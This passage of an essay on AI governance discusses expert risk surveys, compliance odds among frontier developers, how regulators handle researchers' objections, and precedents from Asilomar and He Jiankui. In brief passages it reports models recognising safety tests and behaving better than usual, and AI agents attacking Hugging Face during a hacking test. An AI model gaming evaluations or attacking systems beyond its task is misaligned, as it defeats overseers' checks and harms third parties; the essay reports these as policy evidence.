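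That number is so large partly because they assume the two people forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, and each event had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand forecasts would usually be enough under the same scoring rule. They therefore overstate how hard it is to detect exaggerated forecasts of rare events. But nobody knows whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI, so this doesn't answer their main objection.

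In her defence of ESPAI for AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that applies here too. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a guess when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They argue that the burden of proof should fall on people who want to limit others' freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but someone who thinks the harm would be irreversible could just as reasonably put the burden on developers, and knowing how neural networks work doesn't settle which of them is right.

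Grace makes more modest claims about the surveys than some of the people who quote them. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median researcher saw "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He left out permanent disempowerment, which the survey question also covered, and so made a rough estimate sound more alarming in a debate about regulation.

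Disagreement is another obstacle to using the estimates directly, because whoever chose the panel would in effect choose the policy. Suppose a law halted frontier training whenever a panel's median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was above 1%. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median of 3% would have stopped training, while the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would have let it continue. Even the AI experts differed widely, with a quarter at 0.25% or below and a quarter at 12% or above.

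Expert opinion shouldn't trigger enforcement automatically, but it can be a reason to investigate. If a quarter of a building's engineers thought it might collapse and the rest disagreed, the owner should find out what the worried engineers had seen rather than just average everyone's estimates. Similarly, regulators can ask researchers which test result would change their minds, then require companies to run that test.

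Even if researchers agreed on the probability, a government would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Researchers tend to like AI more than the public does. O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 9% of AI researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate survey. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in the spring 2026 wave of the expert panel, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years. Researchers may have a more accurate view of the benefits, but they are also more likely to receive them.

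O'Donovan and colleagues want more dialogue between researchers and the public, and they worry that a debate dominated by a few powerful voices keeps people from taking part. Few researchers seem preoccupied with this problem. About 0.1% of respondents, or roughly four out of 3,718, named a lack of public involvement as their greatest worry.

The argument for giving the public a say is that people who could lose their lives or jobs should help decide which risks to run. This is a strong reason not to give researchers a veto, whether they are more or less cautious than the public. The case for using researchers' evidence is just as strong as before, because voters and legislators need to know the facts before they can decide which risks to accept.

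### When one breach is enough

For some dangers, the average developer's opinion hardly matters. Once one company releases a dangerous model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it, however careful the other companies are, so a rule against such releases works only if every developer follows it.

Suppose 20 developers each have a 95% chance of following the rule in a given year, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all of them comply is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each has a 99% chance, the chance that all comply is about 82%. These chances are much lower if the rule has to hold for several years.

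| Chance that each developer complies in a year | All 20 comply for one year | All 20 comply for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A high average chance of compliance can hide a developer that won't comply. If 19 developers were certain to comply and one was certain not to, the average would be 95%, but the chance of full compliance would be zero. If the 20 developers decide independently, an average of 95% allows at most a 36% chance that all of them comply, and any difference between their individual chances lowers it. A poll in which 95% of researchers support a rule is even less informative, because it doesn't show whether any of the other 5% run a company.

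In practice, companies' decisions are correlated. One company's breach may push its rivals to follow, while a shared auditor may make them all more careful. If all 20 always made the same choice, the chance of full compliance would rise to 95%, but in the other 5% of cases all of them would break the rule.

A breach also needn't cause a disaster. If one breach in a hundred did, and each developer had a 95% chance of complying, the chance of disaster in a year would be about 1%. For harms that build up gradually, such as a flood of AI-generated misinformation, average compliance matters more because each developer that complies reduces the total harm.

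Checks can reduce the risk of harm even if developers are no more willing to follow the rules. If auditors caught four out of five breaches in time to prevent harm, a developer with a 5% chance of breaking the rule would have only a 1% chance of breaking it without being caught in time. The chance of a year without an uncaught breach would rise from 36% to 82%.

### What to do about researchers who object

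If one developer's researchers object to a rule requiring them to test every model before using it internally, the regulator could try to persuade them, check them more strictly or reconsider the rule. The right response depends on why they object.

If researchers think the danger behind a safety rule is imaginary, the regulator should show them its evidence. But whether people support a rule is a poor guide to whether they follow it, so the regulator shouldn't rely on persuasion when a single breach could be disastrous. If researchers accept the danger but fear losing ground to a rival that skips a required safety test, more arguments about the danger won't help. They need to know that the regulator is checking the rival too.

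A company's researchers might object to a safety test because they have found that it doesn't work, for example because models recognise it and behave better than usual. Stricter checks would then only make everyone follow a useless rule more closely. The regulator should ask the researchers for a better test and find out whether researchers with no stake in the company agree. It should be more suspicious of an objection that the company would drop if its rivals had to comply too.

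The rule should normally stay in force while the regulator considers an objection, or any developer could temporarily suspend it by objecting. An exception should apply when the rule itself creates a danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities. If a law had required more tests of that kind without requiring proper isolation, refusing to run one might have been safer than complying.

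### Two lessons from genetics

Biologists have already tried to govern a dangerous technology by consensus. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could infect people. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met with lawyers and journalists at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

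They agreed to match the containment to the estimated danger, with sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria for riskier experiments, and to postpone the most dangerous ones. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned much of this into guidelines for the research it funded. It relaxed them over the following years as evidence grew that the risks were lower than scientists had feared. Researchers had noticed a possible danger early and designed workable precautions, which fits the case for using their evidence and advice.

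NIH could help enforce the agreement by withdrawing funding from a laboratory that broke the rules. Despite that threat, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of DNA that NIH hadn't yet certified while racing to clone the insulin gene in 1977. Private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Governments have much less financial power over frontier AI developers, which raise their money from investors and customers.

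The scientists at Asilomar also chose what to discuss, and largely left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. The following year, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at its universities and asked a board of residents, most of them not scientists, to study the matter. After months of hearing experts on both sides, the board recommended letting the work continue with extra safeguards, so people who lived near the laboratories helped decide which risks to accept.

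In a later case, a consensus among scientists failed because one researcher with a laboratory acted against it. An international summit on human gene editing declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born the following year. Scientists around the world condemned him, but almost all of them had already opposed such experiments beforehand.

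A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China later made it a specific crime to implant gene-edited embryos. The punishment came after the gene-edited children were born, though it may deter others. Punishing a breach of AI safety rules would be useful only if courts could still function after the breach.

Several scientists in the United States knew about his plans and could have raised the alarm earlier. Some had advised him against the plans, but none made them public. They didn't work for him, so a law that protected only a developer's own employees wouldn't have covered them.
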